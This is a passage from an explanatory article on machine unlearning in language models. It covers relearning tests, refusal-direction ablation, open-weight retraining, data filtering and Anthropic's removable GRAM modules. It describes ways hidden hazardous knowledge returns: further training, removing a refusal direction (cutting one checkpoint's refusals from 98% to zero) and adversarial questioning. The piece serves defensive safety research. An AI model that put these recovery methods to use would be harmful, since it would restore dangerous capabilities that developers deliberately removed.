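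Recovery after further training is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the content again from scratch. Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 to rule this out. Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of 100 invented authors. A tester retrains it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. Knowing the first 50 years doesn't help the model guess the rest, so if it gets those right, it must have kept them. In their experiments, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, as 新智元 reports. Guessing accounts for part of that, but guessing alone would produce a much lower figure. For example, if the original accuracy on four-choice questions were 65%, a model that guessed would reach 38% of it.

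Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define the two possible outcomes. Let $E(\theta)$ be a model's score on a task, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be its weights at the start, after unlearning and after a short round of relearning. Forgetting is reversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0)$$

so that the score collapses and then returns. It is irreversible if

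$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0)$$

so that relearning doesn't help. They add a condition for the result that a developer wants, which is that the lasting damage stays within the forget set. If the retained abilities are gone too, they call the forgetting catastrophic.

In the experiments, Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, received 100 unlearning requests in a row for scientific abstracts and code. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. "Random labels" replaces the correct next tokens with random ones, which pushes the model towards giving all tokens equal probability. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

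| | Forget set, low rate (%) | Retain set, low rate (%) | Forget set, high rate (%) | Retain set, high rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Random labels | 0.1 → 80.8 | 0.4 → 65.3 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 0.0 → 2.8 |
| NPO | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 |

With random labels, both learning rates left the model with almost no accuracy, so those scores couldn't distinguish the two models. After relearning, the model trained at the lower rate was as good as the original, which means the content had only been hidden. The model trained at the rate six times higher still performed very poorly because its content had been destroyed.

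Whenever the forget set stayed lost in these runs, the retain set did too, so none of them achieved targeted, irreversible forgetting. Some relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model had, so they must have learned something new during relearning. This means recovery here doesn't separate old knowledge from new as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's test does.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models' representations layer by layer. The representations had kept most of their structure in the reversible cases but had changed substantially in the irreversible ones. Their theoretical analysis explains how a small change to weights near the output can ruin a model's accuracy while leaving the earlier features intact. Shone and Dunlap's output-level group behaves as this theory describes.

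A single unlearning request had a much smaller effect. At the highest learning rate Xu and colleagues tried for this case, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 60.3%, and relearning brought it back to 76.9%. NPO lowered it only to 75.2%, which left little accuracy for relearning to recover.

### Are refusing models easier to restore?

If refusal training teaches only a new reply, the old answer might return more easily than after target-free training. Yuan and colleagues' measurements suggest that it does, since their refusal-trained model could still continue an old answer much better than their NPO model could.

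*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, compared six checkpoints on WMDP's biology questions, including RMU, NPO, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and "I don't know" training with answer preservation. Its first hypothesis was that the models still had the knowledge but refused to answer. Refusal in chat models often depends on one direction in the representations, so a tester can remove that direction and see whether the answers come back.

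Only one checkpoint had a clean refusal direction, and it was a variant of RMU, a method that doesn't train on refusals. Removing the direction cut its refusal rate from 98% to zero. The checkpoint trained to say "I don't know" had no such direction, so it apparently doesn't decline questions the way a chat model refuses a harmful request. The reply a model was trained to give therefore can't be used to infer how its knowledge is hidden, and these results don't show which models are easier to restore.

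Other comparisons also show no clear advantage for target-free training. In Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, RepBend, which pulls the model towards refusals, resisted attackers with access to the model's internals far better than NPO. Gupta and colleagues found fewer leaks with NPO than with RMU, but they didn't test refusal training. For now, there is no good reason to assume that training without a target removes more knowledge from a model. A fair test would unlearn the same facts with each kind of objective, match the leak rates, and then run Deeb and Roger's test on all the resulting models.

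### When hiding is enough

Defenders can reply that what remains in the weights doesn't matter if nobody can extract it. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the weights, sampling and filters, so its users can't retrain the model or restore its neurons. Even NPO stopped nearly all the prompt-only attacks that Yousefpour and colleagues tried.

*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains why this reply doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Safeguards added after the main training leave the unsafe knowledge in the weights, and a malicious user can easily remove those safeguards by training the model further.

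Even on a company's own servers, adversarial questions or a second attempt can draw out content that some methods only hide. The company may also undo the unlearning by accident when it compresses the model or trains it on new data. It can limit these risks by repeating its tests after every change. Hiding may then be acceptable for a dangerous ability, but not for data removal, which requires that the data no longer influence the model.

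### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid the problem by removing hazardous texts from the data before the main training, so the model never learns the content. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that this filtering could resist malicious retraining more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, without significantly reducing the model's performance.

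A filtered model, trained without the target content, provides the baseline that most recovery tests lack. If an unlearned model regains an ability after a hundred examples and a filtered model needs ten thousand, the unlearned model had kept most of that ability. Unlearning has worked as well as filtering if both models need about the same number of examples.

A model can still learn the filtered content later. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which train on biological sequences instead of text, but that it didn't necessarily last when someone retrained the model. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, raises the same concern about models such as Evo 2, which learns from DNA and which anyone can download and modify. One possible reason is that dangerous and harmless organisms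 follow the same biochemical rules. A model that has learned those rules from harmless sequences may need only a few dangerous ones to learn what was filtered out.

Filtering is also inflexible. If a vetted laboratory needs a model with virology knowledge and the public should get one without it, the developer has to train two models.

### Removable modules

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a way to get both from one training run. Anthropic developed the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of knowledge that people could use for good or harm.

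Let $\theta$ be the model's general weights and $\phi_c$ the weights of the module for category $c$. On ordinary text, the model trains as usual. On text from category $c$, it uses its general knowledge to make predictions, but the program freezes $\theta$ and updates only the module:

$$\phi_c \leftarrow \phi_c - \eta\, \nabla_{\phi_c} \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\eta$ the step size. What the model learns about virology from virology texts therefore collects in the virology module. The developer can delete that module for the public and leave it in place for the laboratory. With four categories, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible versions.

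The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. With a topic switched off, the model performed almost the same as one trained from scratch without that topic. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the training data, with no measurable harm to general performance. The removal also held up about as well as filtering when the researchers retrained the model on a small amount of harmful data. When they used an unlearning method applied after training instead, the knowledge came back with little effort.

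GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between having a module switched on and off widened as the models grew. These models are small by current standards, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its Claude models. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't directly show what someone could do with a model after deleting a module.

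Both filtering and GRAM require the developer to decide what to separate before training, so neither helps with a model that already exists or a person who asks a year after training to be forgotten. They also don't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt.

Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The neuron research gives a small example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which one neuron responds both to questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.
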